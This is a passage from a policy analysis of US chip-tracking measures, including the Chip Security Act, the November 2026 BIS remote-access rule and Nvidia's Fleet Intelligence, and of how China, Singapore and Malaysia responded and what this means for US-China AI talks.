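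Clipper is more relevant to location checks as a commercial warning. CSIS says that European and Asian firms sold alternatives to it on grounds of privacy and sovereignty, and calls the parallels with the Chip Security Act "striking". Even when a product's design is sound, buyers may distrust it because of what its maker's government wants from it. However, people who distrusted Clipper in the 1990s could get good encryption elsewhere, while most countries that distrust Nvidia have no equally good alternative. Even China's best chips still trailed the H200 in late 2026.

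### The engineers' reply

Engineers who favour location checks deny that the checks weaken security, and some companies seem to agree. *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to protect them from theft and other breaches. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, expects such checks to identify the country a chip is in, which is often enough for export control but would be very little help to a thief.

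But Alphabet is monitoring its own property, so its example does not address a buyer's objection to a foreign observer. Any program that responds to outside messages may also contain a bug, and critics described by CSIS warn that "calling home" creates new openings for surveillance or sabotage. One more small program adds little risk for a commercial cloud company, whose servers respond to outside messages all day, but far more for a laboratory that deliberately keeps its machines off the internet.

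The engineers therefore seem to be right about ordinary data centres, as long as the check only reports location. Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, went further and proposed combining proof of location with time-limited licensing. Nvidia's argument about single points of failure has some force against the licensing, and Beijing had reason to expect the two measures to be introduced together.

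### What Beijing let companies buy

China's first steps after the summons fit a security motive fairly well. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government or national security work, where a government that feared a back door would probably start.

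President Trump then said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a more powerful chip, and BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026. Beijing reportedly approved some purchases that month. According to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026), which cites Reuters, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had approval to buy more than 400,000 of the chips between them.

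In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) notes that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then fallen to almost nothing.

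Sales recovered slightly in the autumn. In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue. On 17 November it said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to reassure American regulators while its China business was under scrutiny.

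Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, two people told Reuters in a report CNA published as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales Nvidia recorded. If all of those sales had been for these chips, each would have sold for $4,000, about a tenth of the price of Nvidia's leading chips in 2023. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in another period or the sources' count is too high.

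Low revenue is poor evidence of Beijing's motives, because Washington barred the H200 until the end of 2025 and Nvidia itself stopped shipping in November 2026. Beijing's actions between those dates, when Washington was willing to allow sales and Nvidia was willing to make them, are better evidence.

### Security, dependence and domestic chips

If Beijing had really believed that the H20 contained a back door, it should have worried about the H200 too, since the two chips belong to the same generation. The American licence terms also required third-party testing of the H200 in the United States before it went to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A suspicious buyer would see that testing as an ideal chance to tamper with the chips. Yet Beijing let some of China's largest internet companies, which hold enormous amounts of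 personal data, import them.

The companies don't seem to have been very frightened either. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card.

The rival explanation is that Beijing was reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, according to CNA, that Chinese officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running finished models. This roughly fits a policy of using foreign chips only where domestic ones are not yet good enough. American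 officials had also given Beijing a commercial reason to resist H20 sales. Shortly before the summons, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that these sales could help curb Huawei's growth in China, according to Geopolitechs.

However, the split between training and inference is also consistent with a fear of dependence, because a sudden shutdown would do more damage to services in daily use than to training. The Ministry of State Security had suggested domestically developed chips for sensitive posts, which made buying Chinese chips a security measure as well as an industrial one.

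The chips in Hong Kong help to separate these motives. A government that mainly feared a future American embargo would have good reason to bring in 600,000 powerful chips, since chips already in the country would keep working after supplies stopped. Keeping them out makes more sense if the aim is to protect the market for Chinese chips, or if officials fear that someone could switch the H200s off. But fear of a remote shutdown is hard to reconcile with letting major companies have 10,000 each. Protecting domestic chipmakers therefore seems the best single explanation, motivated by a general wish to depend less on the United States. If so, an American promise to drop location checks would have removed one of Beijing's arguments but probably would not have got many more H200s across the border.

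## American tracking requirements and how other buyer countries have answered

American conditions on countries that still want to buy Nvidia's chips became much stricter in late 2026. By early December, BIS had begun requiring licences for shipments to five more countries, and Nvidia had announced that AI cloud companies outside the United States must use its monitoring software. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some check against smuggling for exported AI chips. None of these measures requires a shutdown function.

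### What the Chip Security Act would require

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version of the act in May 2025, a week after Senator Cotton's. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 28 June, Huizenga offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

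The June text of the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for every data-centre AI chip that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A location check through a landmark server is one way to comply. Auditors could instead visit periodically and count the chips, or a company that Commerce trusts could certify from time to time that all its chips are accounted for. (The bill calls these certificates "attestations", but a company makes them, not a chip.) Commerce could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Politicians still tend to describe the act as a tracking law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, praising it for "implementing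 location verification".

Commerce would choose among these methods and could set different ones for different regions and companies. It would not have to require any location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country that Commerce names. If the company in Johor moved its H100s to Jakarta without permission, it might be breaking export law, but a mechanism that showed only that the chips were not in China would still satisfy this part of the act. The loose distance bounds from landmark servers are therefore often good enough. The definition also matters to buyers because Commerce could later add a country that is not under an arms embargo.

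The deadlines are fairly long. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have until 29 July 2027 to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to propose, until 27 September to publish draft regulations, and until the end of 2027 to finalise them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises these timescales and the word "periodic" in the clause on audits. She argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections, because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the case of the smuggler who filled a Malaysian data centre with 2,400 chips to satisfy inspectors supports her point.

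### Reports to BIS and a register of chips

An earlier draft of the act, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required licence holders to report to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The June 2026 text lets Commerce choose whether to require reports. If it does, companies would have to report on less evidence, whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had gone to a destination of concern and they had had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

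A smuggler could not avoid a report by blocking the check, since blocking it would itself produce one. An honest operator with a faulty cable could also be reported to BIS, although the time allowed for repairs should prevent most such cases. A laboratory that keeps its machines off the internet would fail every remote check and would need an audit instead.

The act would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the information. A host government might care more about this record than about the method of checking. Even if a country persuaded Washington to accept audits instead of signals from the chips, the results could still go into an American record of who has advanced computing power in that country and where.

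Commerce would have little capacity to do the checking itself. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that, under the committee's version, BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. Exporters, cloud companies and Nvidia would therefore do most of the monitoring. This would keep American officials out of foreign data centres, but private companies would hold the data.

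### Whether the act allows a kill switch

To reassure buyers, the June text states that nothing in it "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here means region locking, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area.

This means that the act would not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it would not forbid Commerce from requiring one. The act would also have Commerce study improvements to the mechanisms and report within two years, then every year for three more years. Commerce could then make exporters adopt any improvement it judged appropriate. On the same assumed starting date, improvements from the first study could become compulsory as late as the end of 2030. The studies would cover protection against tampering and "any other method"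 for preventing unauthorised use of chips, which could include stopping a stolen chip from working.

There are good arguments that Commerce could not require kill switches under the act. The act defines a mechanism mostly by its ability to show that a chip has not been diverted, which a shutdown cannot do. Commerce would also have to prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. The drafting history supports the same reading, because the 2025 markup lists "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, and ways to verify their workloads, as subjects for study, and the June 2026 text includes neither. The act therefore looks like a reporting law, and its drafters seem to have wanted it to stay one. A cautious government would still ask why, if that was the intention, the text does not forbid kill switches.

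### What foreign buyers would get in return

The June text makes a modest allowance for the idea that tracking could open up trade. Commerce's reports to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on countries where the chips carry mechanisms. But neither Commerce nor Congress would have to act on these recommendations, and the Congressional Budget Office expected the committee's version to increase the number of licences denied. Tracking could lead to both more denials and easier trade if BIS refused more suspicious orders and approved legitimate ones faster. For now, buyers have only the tracking requirement, with no relaxation of export controls.

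The text makes one concession to other countries' laws. Commerce must explain how its regulations will work in countries that restrict data exports or protect data privacy, and must allow "flexibility" where those laws call for it. A country that passed a law against sending chip locations abroad would have some claim to a different method, such as an audit by a local auditor Commerce considered reliable. This gives importing governments a reason to legislate before the regulations are final, but Commerce would still decide how flexible to be.

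Chips inside the United States are exempt. The Commerce Department could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness too much, enough untracked foreign chips were on the market to undermine the scheme, and other exporting powers had failed to deal with those chips. If enough buyers turned to Huawei to avoid tracking, they might therefore help other buyers avoid it too.

### Megaspeed and the defence bill

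The Chip Security Act moved through Congress for months alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported in July that all three would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill. It also reported significant opposition from the technology industry.

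A scandal at Nvidia then made opposition harder. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), Jensen Huang admitted in November to an extramarital affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly identified as a Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Reports linked the woman to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland writes that her company was under investigation for breaking American export controls. Huang resigned and returned 11 days later.

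Senator Pete Ricketts cited Megaspeed, a company suspected of misdirecting chips, in calling for the Match Act, which he sponsored. The case is a much better argument for tracking chips than for restricting the machines that make them, as the act would. Nvidia's account of Megaspeed includes blocked inspections. If that account is right, it shows the main weakness of audits, which is that they depend on inspectors being let in. A chip can respond to a landmark server even when inspectors are kept out. The operator can block that response too, but under the June text a missing response could lead to a report to BIS.

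Location checks would not settle every suspicion about a company like Megaspeed. A cloud company can keep all its chips where the licence requires and still rent them over the internet to a customer in Shanghai. As TecnoAndroid points out, a chip's location does not show who is using it.

The Korea Times reported that the Senate's version of the defence bill included the three measures by 11 November, but Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, still described the Senate's chip provisions as a proposed amendment on 23 November. The version the House had passed contained nothing comparable. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the final package with minimal changes, and the last committee chairman whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Congress had not yet published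 the final text or voted on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet binding. It was still very likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The November rule

The BIS rule, by contrast, is in force. BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", so it applies while BIS takes public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

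The rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the United Arab Emirates is subject to a similar requirement, with an exception for entities approved in advance. BIS considers that the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

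Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries* reports that BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how effective the country's own export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on its government's behaviour. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond by restricting imports or adding organisations to the Entity List. The United States would take these steps at home, but they would still press a government to enforce American rules.

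A separate part of the rule deals with rented computing power, and it applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A licence is needed if a data centre gives companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 750 H100s, at roughly 16,000 units each:

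$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750$$

The Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s in Johor could rent up to three-quarters of them to a Chinese customer without a licence, but would need one to rent out more. It could not avoid the limit by splitting the customer's work between two linked data centres, because the rule counts their capacity together. Operators who were already over the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's start, or face restrictions on future exports. The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

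An exporter supplying a data centre should have records of how that data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the operator cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS treats this as a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review. An operator in Johor would therefore have to disclose information about its customers to a supplier, even though its chips send back no information. For a cloud company, this could be more sensitive than disclosing the chips' location, since its customers know the building is in Johor but may not want anyone to know they rent space there.

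### How Fleet Intelligence became compulsory

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to help customers run large numbers of chips. Converge Digest reported that customers had to opt in, and that Nvidia said the service had no kill switch, back door or hardware tracking and could not change how a chip was set up. This was consistent with Nvidia's public argument against kill switches at the time.

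According to Nvidia's technical description, the program that customers install reads the chips' usage, power draw, temperature and faults, along with information about the server and its network. It continuously sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where customers can view them. Customers can also save a sample of the output locally to see what data the program sends.

On the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also verifies integrity once a day or on request. The chip signs measurements of its configuration with a key that traces back to Nvidia, and a second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, support the monitoring but not this form of attestation, so a BIS auditor has weaker evidence that their readings come from the hardware named in them.

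Nvidia announced that the tool would become compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States on 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified at a public Senate hearing. Nvidia would also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still in their authorised locations, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Eastland points out that an industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and perhaps technically infeasible.

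Nvidia did not give a starting date for the requirement or explain exactly how it would establish a chip's location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the tool uses communication delays, which would make it similar to the landmark method, but Nvidia's technical description does not mention this feature. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia also did not disclose any penalty for refusing, though it could presumably decline to supply the customer again. By then the tool covered more than 100,000 chips, equal to about a tenth of the leading-edge chips Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone.

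The software gives an outsider considerably more information than a simple location check would. Like usage metering, it shows how hard each chip is working from moment to moment, which may reveal when a customer is training a large model. Nvidia linked the audits only to identity and location, but if it keeps the other readings, BIS could try to demand them from Nvidia in the United States. Under Huizenga's text, an audit or a plain location check would suffice instead, so Nvidia's own condition is more intrusive in this respect than the bill Congress was about to pass.

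No American statute required Fleet Intelligence when Nvidia announced it, so a Malaysian neocloud that installs the tool is meeting a supplier's terms, which is hard to call an exercise of American state power in Malaysia. But Nvidia announced the tool under heavy pressure from Congress and designed those terms to serve BIS audits. If Commerce later accepts Fleet Intelligence as a mechanism under the Chip Security Act, the terms will differ much less from a government requirement.

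### American and foreign owners in the same city

All of these measures are less strict for American companies than for foreign ones. The table shows how they would apply to different owners of a data centre in Johor. The last column describes the June 2026 text, under which Commerce would still have to choose the method.

| Owner | Licence for new chips under the November rule | Fleet Intelligence | Check under the Chip Security Act |
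|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company | Not needed, if the exporter meets the reporting terms | Optional | The company's own periodic certificates could be enough, if it keeps secure control of the chips |
| Malaysian neocloud | Needed, with a case-by-case review | Compulsory | An audit, a location check or another method; certificates only if Commerce considers the company reliable |
| Malaysian university with its own cluster | Needed, with a case-by-case review | Optional | The same as for the neocloud |

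The security argument for the difference is that BIS can fine an American company or prosecute its managers at home, so it has less need to watch the company's machines abroad. But chips can still be diverted from an American company's data centre, and the limit on renting to Chinese customers applies to every owner in the table.

As a result, foreign companies can obtain chips for use in Malaysia more easily than Malaysian companies can. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, mentions an American reseller, International Computer Concepts, that has set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia and now has to work out how the new conditions affect it. The grievance is about discrimination between companies, so a less intrusive location check would not remove it.

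### Singapore's answer

Singapore's government offers to facilitate American checks but says it does not enforce other countries' export controls. These positions are consistent because American officials would visit a warehouse with Singapore's consent, and by declining to enforce American export law, Singapore keeps the right to decide what its own police and customs officers do.

Singapore can still act against smugglers under its own law. It charged three men with fraud in a case involving Nvidia's chips, and those charges did not depend on American export controls.

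It is less clear how far Singapore's offer to help with checks applies to chips that report automatically. Singapore knows who is being checked when American officials ask to visit a particular company, and it can refuse, but it has no request to approve when a neocloud's servers send readings to Nvidia all day. Its general willingness to help makes an objection to such reports less likely, but is hard to read as consent to every mechanism that Commerce might later require.

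Under the November rule, BIS will consider cooperation on enforcement when it decides on licences. Singapore's help with checks should therefore count in favour of its buyers, but declining to enforce American controls could count against them.

### Malaysia's answer

Malaysia has gone further towards controlling the chips itself. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, and its trade ministry promised strict legal action against anyone who broke its laws. The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* comments that this effectively makes Malaysia an extension of American export controls. That fairly describes the policy's effect, but in legal terms the policy avoids the sovereignty objection, because Malaysian officials enforce a Malaysian rule on Malaysian territory, and Malaysia can repeal it.

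The permits did not exempt Malaysia from the November rule. Shortly before BIS released the rule, the trade minister said data centres in Malaysia would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Malaysia has since said it will comply with the American requirements, and has asked the US government which firms import the chips.

That request suggests that Malaysia's problem is more that it knows too little about the chips on its territory than that the chips reveal too much. BIS and Nvidia may know more than the Malaysian government about who in Johor owns H100s. The register in the Chip Security Act would widen that gap unless the United States shared it, and nothing in the June text requires it to. The disclosure rule for data centres would give Malaysia its own list to compare with the American one. If the lists differed, both governments would know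 which buildings to check.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has refused to accept limits on investors from outside the United States. His refusal concerns investment and production, not tracking. A country can let every chip in its data centres report its location and still welcome a Chinese company that wants to build a factory. The two policies conflict when the company wants computing power, because the November rule restricts what a Chinese-owned company can rent in Malaysia, even if the chips report their locations accurately.

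Neither government has publicly repeated Beijing's complaint about the H20. Like the EU's request in Washington for guaranteed access to chips, their answers concern supply, information or investment. This is some evidence that location checks alone worry these buyers less than the sovereignty argument would predict. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because BIS has told both countries that their cooperation will affect their licences. A Malaysian official who disliked the checks would have good reason not to say so while Malaysian companies were waiting for chips.

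## Whether the objections make agreements on AI harder to reach

Malaysia can accept American location checks as the price of buying chips. An agreement to limit AI training would ask more of governments, since each would have to supply evidence about its own computing and believe the evidence its rivals supplied. Some of that evidence might come from chips, and Ansari counts sovereignty concerns among the principal threats to governing AI in this way. The worry is that the United States, by using chips to enforce its export rules now, will make other governments unwilling to rely on them later. Spelled out, this is a causal claim:

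1. The United States tracks chips abroad under its own law, which gives other governments a reason to distrust American hardware.
2. An agreement to limit AI would rely on the same hardware, or on the same suppliers, to check what each party was doing.
3. Governments that distrust the hardware as a tool of American export law will also distrust it as a tool of the agreement.

Therefore an agreement becomes less likely.

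The objections might lead governments to refuse to negotiate about AI at all or, less drastically, to negotiate but reject any check that runs on chips. Most of the evidence so far bears on the first possibility.

### Distrust before the tracking bills

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, a year before Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Former Biden administration officials have said that the Chinese side tied progress on AI safety to removing those controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national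 security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

These accounts are largely American, and Chinese officials might describe the meeting differently. If the accounts are right, Beijing's distrust predates the tracking bills and had a different cause. Researchers had proposed controls built into chips before the meeting, but the reported complaint was that the United States would not sell China its best chips. An assurance that the H100 has no tracker would not help a Chinese company that cannot buy one.

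Tracking could still have added to the distrust. When Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20 in 2025, it cited American talk of tracking and remote shutdown. The older suspicion also persists. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

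Distrust did not prevent every agreement on AI. In November 2024, six months after their Geneva talks and with the export controls still in place, the United States and China agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. However, neither could check the other's compliance by tracking where an Nvidia chip was or how hard it was working, so the agreement did not require either to trust the other's hardware.

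### Whose chips an agreement would check

The claim assumes that an agreement would depend on American hardware, but China is becoming less dependent on it. The research firm TrendForce, quoted by The Korea Times, expected Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026. It projected that the share held by Nvidia, AMD and other foreign suppliers would fall from 34 per cent to 21 per cent in a year.

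An agreement between the United States and China would therefore increasingly have to check Chinese chips in Chinese data centres. Beijing's doubts about Nvidia would matter less there, and the harder problem might be persuading Washington to believe a signed report from a Huawei processor. (TrendForce's figures describe a year's market, so they understate how many older American chips are still running in China.)

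American hardware matters more for the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027. An agreement limiting how much AI training Chinese companies did would have to cover those data centres too. Many of them use Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia's firmware and signing keys would again be part of the problem.

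An agreement might also avoid checks inside chips. It could use visits by inspectors and power monitoring, which Ansari rates as deployable today for finding large clusters. Data centres already meter their electricity, and infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared site by its heat.

These methods are much better at finding a big building than at showing what happens inside it. Training the BLOOM language model used about 3,600 kWh a day. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses 2.4 million kWh a day, as much as 667 such training runs at once:

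$$\frac{100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 24\ \text{h}}{3{,}600\ \text{kWh}} \approx 667$$

An inspector reading the site's power meter would know that the site was large but could easily miss one extra training run. The inspector also couldn't tell AI training from a climate simulation by the meter alone, and Ansari notes that no published study measures how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm. Two governments could probably use power readings and visits to enforce a limit on the size of each other's clusters, but to enforce one on the size of a single training run, they would need to monitor the computation more directly.

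If an agreement did use American chips, only some of the distrust would carry over. Other countries would consent to the controls by signing, but they would still fear dependence because Nvidia would hold the key that signs new firmware, whichever body read the reports. That fear would probably remain until the parties shared control of the mechanism.

### Friction in trade

People who warn that tracking will isolate the United States may mean that it will cause trade disputes, that customers will buy elsewhere, or that governments will refuse to negotiate about AI. Any of these can happen without the others.

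Trade disputes are well documented. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released its rule on remote access, China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition". The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Although the ministry mentioned sovereignty, the rule it opposed restricts who can buy and rent American computing power and does not make chips report their location.

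Even this dispute did not escalate at once. A week later the ministry extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment, and China could easily have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, but still had many options.

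### Whether tracking loses customers or wins exports

CSIS warns that chip tracking could help chipmakers in Europe and Israel win customers, because governments and companies in Asia and the Middle East might prefer products that seem politically neutral, even if they are technically no better. As precedents, it cites the Clipper chip and the decisions by Spain, Portugal and Switzerland to abandon or reconsider buying the F-35. But it lists rising costs among those countries' reasons, so the F-35 example does not show how many customers a seller would lose because of control features alone.

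TrendForce's figures show customers moving from Nvidia to Huawei on a huge scale, but they cannot show the effect of tracking. Washington restricted what Nvidia could sell in China and Beijing capped what companies could buy, so few of those customers were choosing freely between a tracked American chip and an untracked Chinese one.

CSIS estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. A company would take in that much by selling 12,500 chips at $40,000 each, so a well-funded rival could probably afford it. Time is a greater obstacle, because major design changes typically take two to three years from concept through validation. If a European company started in December 2026 in response to Nvidia's tracking requirement, it would have a validated design between late 2028 and late 2029. The lack of such a rival in 2026 is therefore no reason to dismiss the warning.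 Huawei already has chips to sell and could benefit sooner.

Supporters of tracking reply that it would allow more exports, because officials who could see where chips were would have less reason to refuse licences. This is plausible for smuggling. But the Institute for Progress expected smuggled chips to supply only 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, less than a quarter of what it expected from overseas rental. If Washington worries mainly about rental, which a location check cannot detect, proof that every chip was still in Johor would give it only a limited reason to approve more sales to Johor. (The Institute made these forecasts before the November rule, which may reduce rental considerably.)

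Researchers could test CSIS's warning by looking at what buyers order when they can choose between tracked and untracked chips of similar price and performance. They could test the supporters' reply by comparing export licence approval rates and waiting times for chips with and without location checks. Neither test could show much yet, because Nvidia announced its compulsory checks only at the end of November 2026 and the Chip Security Act was not yet law.

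CSIS accepts part of the supporters' reasoning. It proposes voluntary verification, with faster access to American technology for companies that take part, so it seems to object mainly to making verification compulsory. The number of companies that joined or stayed out of such a scheme would be useful evidence.

### The talks of autumn 2026

If disputes over chips stopped governments negotiating about AI, the United States and China should have struggled to start talks in 2026, and they did start slowly. Alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, led officials to explore an emergency channel before President Trump visited Beijing in May. But the leaders signed nothing on AI there, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

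On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led trade talks in New York that also covered AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said export controls did not come up in the AI discussion. Days later, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House gave matching accounts of both outcomes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

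Beijing's agreement to talk is good evidence against the strong reading. It came less than 14 months after Beijing summoned Nvidia over the H20, and while the Chip Security Act was moving through Congress. By Greer's account, Beijing had also dropped the link between AI safety and export controls that its officials had insisted on in Geneva.

China's silence about chips has several possible explanations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China has grown more confident that it can make its own. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, suggests that neither government would admit to progress on such a sensitive issue, and that Beijing probably sought private assurances about new restrictions. The American side had also taken export controls that it considered matters of national security "off the table" in the trade talks, so Chinese officials may have seen no point in raising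 them. Greer also speaks for only one of the two delegations, so his account may be incomplete.

The plans for the next round of talks did not require anyone to trust a chip. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to discuss how to grade AI risks, what incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent adds exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release. Verification could still come up, because Yuyuan Tantian wanted consequences for a government that failed to report an incident, and the other government could apply them only if it found out about the incident.

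The BIS rule of 16 November came three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Trump's opening remarks and China's official summary did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

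The American and Chinese governments set 27 November for their next AI dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought the chance of AI safety talks had probably fallen by then. She blamed the scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China and the resulting fight within the American government, which left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. Her explanation concerns disorder in Washington more than distrust of American hardware.

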